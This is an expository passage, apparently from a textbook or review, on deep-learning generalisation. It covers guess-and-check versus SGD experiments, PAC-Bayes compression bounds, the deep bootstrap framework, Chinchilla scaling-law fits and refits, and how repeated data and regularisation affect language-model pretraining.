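For linear models, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest parameter vector that fits the data. Chatterjee and Zielinski propose a related mechanism for deep networks in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022). Each step follows the average of the individual examples' gradients. Gradients that point in similar directions reinforce each other, so training learns patterns shared by many examples faster than peculiarities of single examples.

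They illustrate this with a linear model and four training examples. Up to signs, each example has one feature of its own and one feature that all four share, and its outcome is 1. The shared feature's weight receives four times the gradient of each individual feature's weight, so gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each individual feature. For a new example with the shared feature and a new feature of its own, this solution predicts 0.8. A solution that memorises the data, with weights of 1 on the individual features and 0 on the shared feature, also has zero training loss but predicts 0 for the new example.

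If gradient descent starts at the memorising solution, it stays there because the gradient is already zero. This is a simplified version of Liu and colleagues' experiment. An explanation based on the optimiser's bias must therefore include the random start, and perhaps momentum or regularisation.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measured how similar the gradients of different examples were in several image classifiers, and found that the similarity differed greatly between real and random datasets. They also replaced the plain average of the gradients with more robust averages, which suppress directions shared by only a few examples, and this reduced memorisation. The intervention is better evidence than the measurement because it changes the proposed cause directly.

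The norm of the parameters is a less reliable explanation for the difference in test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset exactly with a kernel method, which finds the minimum-norm solution. The solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%.

### Crediting the landscape

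Another possibility, called the volume hypothesis, is that most parameters that fit the training data also predict well, so almost any optimiser would do. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports an early test with VGG13, a small convolutional network. Eleven gradient methods and two others all produced networks that predicted far better than a linear model, though not equally well.

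Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the hypothesis by removing the optimiser in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" method draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. This is feasible only for tiny problems, because random guessing gets 16 yes-or-no labels right once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. They therefore used two classes at a time, 2 to 32 training images and LeNet, a convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters. LeNet is large enough to fit the training set while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so solutions that generalise badly did exist. The guessed networks still reached test accuracies comparable to those of networks trained with SGD.

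That comparison holds only between networks whose training losses are similar after their weights are rescaled. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have higher losses. But if SGD tends to find lower-loss networks that predict better, that tendency is an implicit bias, and the comparison removes it.

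Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the test and found a problem with the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which produces large scores. Once SGD has classified every image correctly, large scores make the loss and its gradient tiny, so training almost stops while the margin is still small. Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

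| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, original starting weights | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer does not change the predicted classes. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already had zero training error, and further training improved almost all of them.

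Widening the networks improved the ones that SGD found but left the guessed ones about the same, which suggests that the improvement comes from the optimiser. Deepening them made the guessed networks worse and the SGD networks either worse or no different, so Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because their training sets had at most a few dozen images.

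Theory supports both sides. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices must recover a low-rank table of numbers from too few measurements. They proved that widening the matrices makes guess and check worse, until it does no better than ignoring the data. In the linear case, each entry of a wide random product is a sum of many small terms, so the entries behave like independent normal variables, and fitting some of them gives no information about the rest. According to earlier results, gradient descent from small random weights recovers the table well, so this was the first proved case in which good predictions require gradient descent.

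Greater depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks with suitably normalised weights, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check becomes perfect as the number of layers grows. Multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a matrix of nearly rank one, so random deep networks are already biased towards simple tables. This result conflicts with Peleg and Hein's finding on depth, which Alexander and colleagues suggest may come from confounding factors in the experiments.

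For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a positive result. Suppose one picks uniformly among all bounded weights with which a network of width m and K layers fits the data, and a smaller network of width m₀ and K₀ layers matches the true function. The probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most of order

m₀K₀mK/n,

up to logarithmic factors. The reason is that a small network fits inside a large one in many ways. If the outgoing weights of the spare neurons are close to zero, their incoming weights can be almost anything, so the copies of the small network take up a large volume.

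With m₀ = 10, K₀ = 3, m = 1,000 and K = 10, three million examples give a bound of 0.1 if logarithmic factors are ignored, although the large network has about nine million weights. Those factors make the actual bound much weaker. The result also allows a fraction ε of the labels to be wrong. The error is then of order mε for suitably deep networks, so at this width the bound is useful only if far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

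The two theories are compatible. If n stays fixed while the width grows, Madhow and Wang's bound also rises above 1. The volume hypothesis can't hold for every learning problem, because Burla and Livni constructed a convex problem in which every near-minimiser, including a randomly chosen one, predicts badly while one pass of SGD succeeds.

The evidence suggests that architecture accounts for much of the test accuracy and the optimiser adds to it. On Peleg and Hein's digits, randomly sampled networks that fit the training data were right 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and SGD added another 13 points. The comparison is infeasible on all of CIFAR-10, because random guesses would match all the training labels about once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

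### Bounds that depend on the trained network

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that these results don't require a new theory of generalisation, because a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still have a soft preference for simple functions. Wilson's example is a polynomial of very high degree, with a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the power of x. If the data points lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, but it can also fit pure noise when no simpler function fits the data.

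Older statistical bounds can express this preference. Before seeing the data, give each predictor h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights are called a prior. For a single fixed predictor, Hoeffding's inequality states that the error rate on new data exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Choose t separately for each predictor so that this probability equals δP(h). The probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor satisfies

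F(h) ≤ F_n(h) + √([log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)]/(2n)).

Like a uniform bound, this one holds for all predictors at once, however training found them. But its allowance is smaller for predictors with a larger prior weight, so the existence of bad minimisers does not make the bound vacuous for good ones.

A compression method provides a suitable prior. If a file of C bits describes the predictor, P(h) can be about 2^(−C), so log(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to one kilobyte has an allowance of 0.24. The Inception network takes up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter, so its allowance would be 19, which is useless.

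The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. A network that fits random CIFAR-10 labels has a true error rate of 0.9, so its allowance must almost always be at least 0.9, and the network therefore can't be compressed below about 15 kilobytes. A network that fits the real labels may be much more compressible.

PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", extend the idea from one predictor to a probability distribution Q over predictors. They replace log(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. If many nearby parameters work equally well, Q can spread over them instead of specifying one exactly, which makes the divergence smaller.

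PAC-Bayes bounds can be applied to guess and check, which draws networks at random from a prior until one fits the training data. Let p be the probability that a single draw fits, and let Q be the prior restricted to the draws that fit. The KL divergence from Q to the prior is then log(1/p). *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses such a bound for classifiers. With n = 10,000 training examples and p = 10⁻⁸⁷, the standard PAC-Bayes formula limits the average error rate of the fitting networks to about 10%. Most fitting networks can therefore generalise well even when they are too rare to find by guessing.

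### How tight the bounds are

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first such bounds at that scale. They were barely informative, and the paper describes them as far from tight. It estimates that if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy could be compressed to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size the paper reached, the formula above would limit its error rate to 36%, close to the true 30%.

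Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further. They fixed random starting weights and a random low-dimensional subspace around them, and trained only the coordinates within that subspace. They also rounded the coordinates to a few shared values and used shorter codes for the common ones. The resulting upper bounds on the error rate hold with probability at least 95%:

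| Dataset | Prior fixed in advance | Prior fitted to part of the training data | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

These bounds assume that training and new images come independently from the same distribution. They also apply to the compressed network, not to the larger one people normally use.

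The lower figures depend on a prior that has already learned from some of the training images. Lotfi and colleagues found that testing this prior on the remaining images gave bounds about as good as earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes results. Such a bound works much like a held-out test, so they consider the fixed-prior figures more useful for explaining why networks predict well. Wilson cites the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight without mentioning that its prior was learned from training images. With a fixed prior the bound is 58.2%, which is better than guessing but far above the 5% error rate of a well-trained ResNet18.

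A held-out test measures a network's error rate far better than any of these bounds. With 10,000 test images and a single network chosen beforehand, the same formula gives an allowance of 1.2 percentage points. The bounds are useful only if they help explain the error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, question whether they do. Both researchers report that Lotfi and colleagues' bound, the tightest so far, fails their tests in both of its components, which they call bias and complexity.

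Measures based on the size of the weights also predicted test error poorly. For ResNet-50 on small Fashion-MNIST samples, changing the optimiser from SGD to Adam lowered one such measure, the path norm, from about 10⁵ to 10⁻¹. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold then raised it to at least 10⁵ again, although neither change affected the test error much.

A bound based on the probability p did better. It ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the correct order of difficulty and fell with test error as the sample grew. But Zhang and Louis calculate p with an approximation that leaves out both the optimiser and feature learning, so the result is the same for Liu and colleagues' networks with 85% and 56% test accuracy.

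A compression bound could in principle distinguish those two networks, but only after training has produced them. The optimiser has to fit the data and also find a network that compresses well, and the bound does not explain why SGD finds one. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress better after training and calls the reason an open question. One suggested explanation is that simple solutions take up a larger share of the volume as networks grow. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, though, wider networks predicted better only when trained with SGD.

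## Training on fresh data, from image classifiers to language models

When a network fits its training set perfectly, its training error is zero, so the gap between test and training error is just the test error and explains nothing. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) instead compares the training run with a hypothetical one that never sees the same example twice. Language-model pretraining often comes close to this hypothetical run, so the comparison also helps explain why pretraining loss follows such simple formulas and what changes when no fresh text is left.

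### The same run on fresh examples

Let θ_t be the parameters after t steps of training on a fixed sample. Let φ_t be the parameters after t steps of the same procedure, with the same network and step sizes, but with new examples at every step. Then

F(θ_t) = F(φ_t) + [F(θ_t) − F(φ_t)].

The first term describes how fast the optimiser lowers the population risk when data are unlimited. The bracketed term measures how much reusing a finite sample raises that risk. Neither term involves the training loss, unlike the optimisation error ρ.

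Measuring the first term takes far more data than most people have. CIFAR-10 is too small, so Nakkiran and colleagues used an image generator to produce about six million similar images and labelled them with an accurate classifier. In one run, they trained a network on 50,000 of these images for 100 passes. In the other, they trained it on five million images for a single pass. With 128 images per step, a full run took about 39,000 steps. They measured the average probability that the network gave to wrong classes, and stopped both runs early if the training error of the first run fell to 1%.

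The two runs ended with similar test errors for a range of standard networks and step sizes. Nakkiran and colleagues also tried 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, and the two errors were often within 3% of each other.

This gives a different account of why some architectures predict better. One experiment compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent all the same functions. Both fitted the 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network had a much lower test error. It also learned much faster on fresh data, and each network's test error was nearly the same whether it trained on fresh data or reused the 50,000 images. The gap in test error can therefore be explained by faster learning on the population risk, whereas the usual explanation is that SGD has an implicit bias towards better minimisers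 in the convolutional network. The experiment does not show why convolution speeds up learning.

Adding training images helped mainly because the network took longer to fit them all, and random cropping and flipping helped for the same reason. Until the network had fitted all the images, the run on reused images performed about as well as the run on fresh ones.

### Where the gap is large

No theorem guarantees that the gap is small for deep networks. Stability bounds do not help, because they also limit the difference between test and training error, and that difference was often large in these experiments.

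The comparison also depends on when training stops, because the network stops changing once it has fitted its sample, while the run on fresh data keeps improving. The choice of measure matters just as much. The test loss differed greatly between the two runs even when the error did not, because fitting a fixed sample makes the network overconfident, as in logistic regression on separable data.

Nakkiran and colleagues found larger gaps with small samples and without data augmentation. They also constructed a linear regression problem with a large gap. It has 1,000 features, ten with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.1, and the outcome equals the first feature. Gradient descent on the population risk learns this perfectly. With only 20 examples, the 990 weak features act like a ridge penalty of about 990 × 0.1/20 = 5, as in the junk-feature example, so a model that fits the examples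 exactly recovers only about a sixth of the true coefficient. Its test error is about 0.7, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

Their networks started from random or pretrained weights, so the results do not cover the bad starting points that Liu and colleagues built from random labels.

### Language models that see each example once

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss extends the logistic loss from two outcomes to many. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text.

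If training uses each piece of text only once, every batch is fresh, as in one-pass SGD. A batch's expected loss before the update is then the population risk F(θ_t), and its expected gradient is ∇F(θ_t). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) therefore used the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss.

This training loss is a running record of losses on text the model had not yet seen. It differs from the empirical risk F_n of the final parameters, which could be lower because the model has since learned from that text. If the corpus contains many near-duplicates, the training loss is not a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text.

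With fresh data, the gap due to reuse is zero by definition, so the loss curve is reliable without a uniform bound over all transformers. The remaining problem is optimisation under a computing budget. Training takes about C = 6dn arithmetic operations for d parameters and n tokens, so under a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text.

### A scaling formula as an error decomposition

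Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They modelled the final loss as

F(θ̂) ≈ E + A/d^α + B/n^β,

where E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. They based the formula on an exact decomposition of the population risk:

F(θ̂) = F° + [F(θ*) − F°] + [F(θ̂) − F(θ*)].

E estimates F°, which for text is the entropy, the unpredictability that no model can remove. A/d^α represents the first bracket, the approximation error. B/n^β represents the other bracket and combines statistical and optimisation error, because in one-pass training n is both the sample size and the amount of optimisation.

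The decomposition does not imply power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues motivated them with the known approximation rate of 1/√d for two-layer networks and the known convergence rate of 1/√n for stochastic gradient methods. Neither result covers transformers, and the fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28 instead of ½. The formula also assumes that the last bracket does not depend on d. Its terms therefore describe measured losses and are not derived bounds.

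The formula does give a rule for dividing the budget. Substituting n = C/(6d) and setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/d^α = βB/n^β,

so the best d grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted exponent was 0.46, and two methods that did not use the formula gave 0.50 and 0.49. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate. Earlier advice, based on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), was to respond to a tenfold budget with a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the earlier work's use of one step-size schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

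They tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every subset of the Pile, a standard collection of text.

### What later fits changed

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again.

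| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | About 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | About 20 |

The last column is for a budget like Chinchilla's. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the original formula was inconsistent with the model it was meant to support.

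Part of the problem was rounding. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest was optimisation error in the fit. Fitting the five constants means minimising an average loss over training runs, and that problem may have local minima. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to start the optimiser from every point of a grid, here 4,500 points, and keep the best result. But Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the losses instead of summing them, and the small values led the optimiser to stop too soon. This also made their confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals so narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

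With the new constants, the formula divides the losses of the two models as follows.

| Model | Irreducible loss | Model-size term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher had too little data for its size. But the refit changed E by 0.12, which is larger than either of the other two terms in Chinchilla's loss, so it would be unwise to treat the fitted E as a measurement of the entropy of text.

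Newer work questions the form of the equation as well as its constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the equation predicts the losses of larger runs poorly, and worse as the gap in computation grows. *Skaling* (2026) replaces the sum with a form in which model size and data interact. On one large set of runs, this cut the error by about two thirds when extrapolating to larger models and by more than half when extrapolating to more data. If the terms interact, treating each as a separate source of error is only an approximation.

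### A linear model in which the terms can be derived

Classical statistical bounds include a variance term that grows with the number of parameters, but the scaling formula has no such term. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, explain why in a model simple enough for proofs. The outcome is a linear function of infinitely many normally distributed features, plus noise, and the learner is given only d random combinations of those features. It runs one pass of SGD over n examples, with a step size that starts at η and shrinks during training.

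Suppose the eigenvalues of the feature covariance are λ_j = j^(−a) with a > 1, and the true coefficients are about equally large in every direction. As with gradient descent for least squares, n steps are enough to learn direction j only if ηλ_jn is at least about 1. That leaves roughly the first k = (ηn)^(1/a) directions, if d is at least that large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess risk over the best possible predictor has three parts:

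- d^(1−a), the signal that d parameters cannot represent;
- k^(1−a), the signal in directions that SGD has not yet learned;
- σ²k/n, the noise fitted in the directions it has learned.

With η and σ² constant, the third part is at most of the same order as the second, so the total has the form of the scaling formula. The exponents, a − 1 for model size and (a − 1)/a for data, match those in the random-feature model from the budget analysis. For a = 2 and a million examples, k is 1,000. Raising d from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the first part from 0.001 to 0.00001 and leaves the variance at 0.001. The variance of an exact minimiser of the empirical risk would instead rise from about 0.001 to 0.1. Training for one pass works like early stopping, leaving the extra parameters too undertrained to fit noise.

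In simulations with a = 2, the fitted model and data exponents were 1.07 and 0.49, against predictions of 1 and 0.5. Lin and colleagues conjecture that language models follow clean scaling formulas for the same reason. The analogy is loose, because the proof assumes a correct linear model and the squared loss. The predicted data exponent is also always smaller than the model exponent. The original Hoffmann fit has the same ordering, but in the refit the data exponent is slightly larger, 0.366 against 0.348, with standard errors of about 0.02.

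*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) extends the theory to T steps over the same n examples. The number of learned directions becomes (ηT)^(1/a), so with more passes SGD learns more of the signal but also fits more noise. Suppose the signal in direction j, λ_jθ*_j², has average size j^(−b). If b is less than a, much of the signal lies in directions that SGD learns slowly, and reuse helps for about n^(a/b − 1) passes. Up to that point, repeated examples are as good as new ones, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

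Take a = 2, b = 1.5, a million examples and enough parameters to make the approximation error negligible:

| Passes | Directions learned | Unlearned signal | Fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.1 |

About 100 passes is best. If b is at least a, one well-tuned pass achieves the best rate in this theory, so reusing the data does not improve it. These results depend on assumptions about the data, since in the worst convex problems a second pass can undo the progress made in the first.

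### How many passes help a language model

The supply of text grows more slowly than computing power, so developers increasingly train on the same text more than once. A widely used rule from Muennighoff and co-workers (2023) is that training for up to about four epochs, or passes over the data, works nearly as well as training on fresh text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, show that the number depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each run with a run of the same length on fresh text. Their excess loss is Nakkiran and colleagues' gap, measured for language models and in terms of loss. For R epochs over n distinct tokens it was about

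0.02 z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1)d/n.

A model with 100 million parameters trained on 500 million tokens has z = 0.6 after four epochs, and the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.012. After sixteen epochs, z = 3 and the formula gives about 0.066.

A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. In runs of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

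Training for too many epochs raises the test loss even though the training loss keeps falling. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with two billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, at 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number stayed near four for web text and between 2.5 and 3.1 for computer code. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* that test loss was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs on smaller corpora of 10 to 100 million tokens, and that larger models again reached this minimum sooner.

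Many earlier formulas treat repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text. Such a formula can never predict that repetition leaves a model worse off than a single epoch, yet this happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check. They got a much better fit by adding a fourth term:

E + A/d^α + B/(Rn)^β + G((R − 1)d/n)^p.

When training data are repeated, the formula again includes a term that grows with the number of parameters, as the variance does in classical bounds. Repetition also limits how much extra computation can reduce the loss. For 500 million distinct tokens, the lowest predicted loss was at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range studied, using more computation for a larger model, more epochs or both raised the predicted loss.

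The order of the repeats matters too. Showing the model each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the test loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly removed the gap between the losses on seen and unseen text, so a model can predict poorly even when its training and test losses are close.

The effect of repeating data depends on the kind of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that when a pretrained model learns from long worked solutions on a fixed training budget, more passes over fewer examples can give better results than one pass over more examples.

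### What regularisation changes

Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout, so their epoch counts apply to unregularised training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) repeats text up to 16 times with weight decay of 0.5, 1 and 3, and Chai and Xiong cite it as evidence that weight decay makes repetition less harmful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) searched for the best settings over 16 to 64 epochs for a model with 72 million parameters and 8 to 32 epochs for models with 257 and 664 million. Larger models still did best with fewer epochs, and they needed stronger weight decay.

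Changing the repeated text can also help. Chai and Xiong randomly varied how words split into tokens, so the model rarely saw the same sequence twice. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs but raised it slightly at four or fewer, when there was little overfitting to prevent.

Another option is to train several models separately on the same text and average their outputs. Yang and colleagues found that averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width, using the same amount of computation. Averaging also reduced the rise in test loss late in training and moved the best stopping point later.

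They explain this with a random-feature model trained on the squared loss. If S is the expected squared error of one model and P is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input, the average of K models has an expected squared error of

P + (S − P)/K.

When the number of parameters equals the number of examples and the outcomes have no noise, S keeps growing with training time while P stays bounded. Averaging models reduces S, so larger ensembles can often train for longer. In one case the best training time for K models grows as K^(2/3), so eight models should train about four times as long as one. In another case the best training time stays bounded no matter how many models there are. Averaging cannot reduce P, which includes the error that all the models share because they were trained on the same text.
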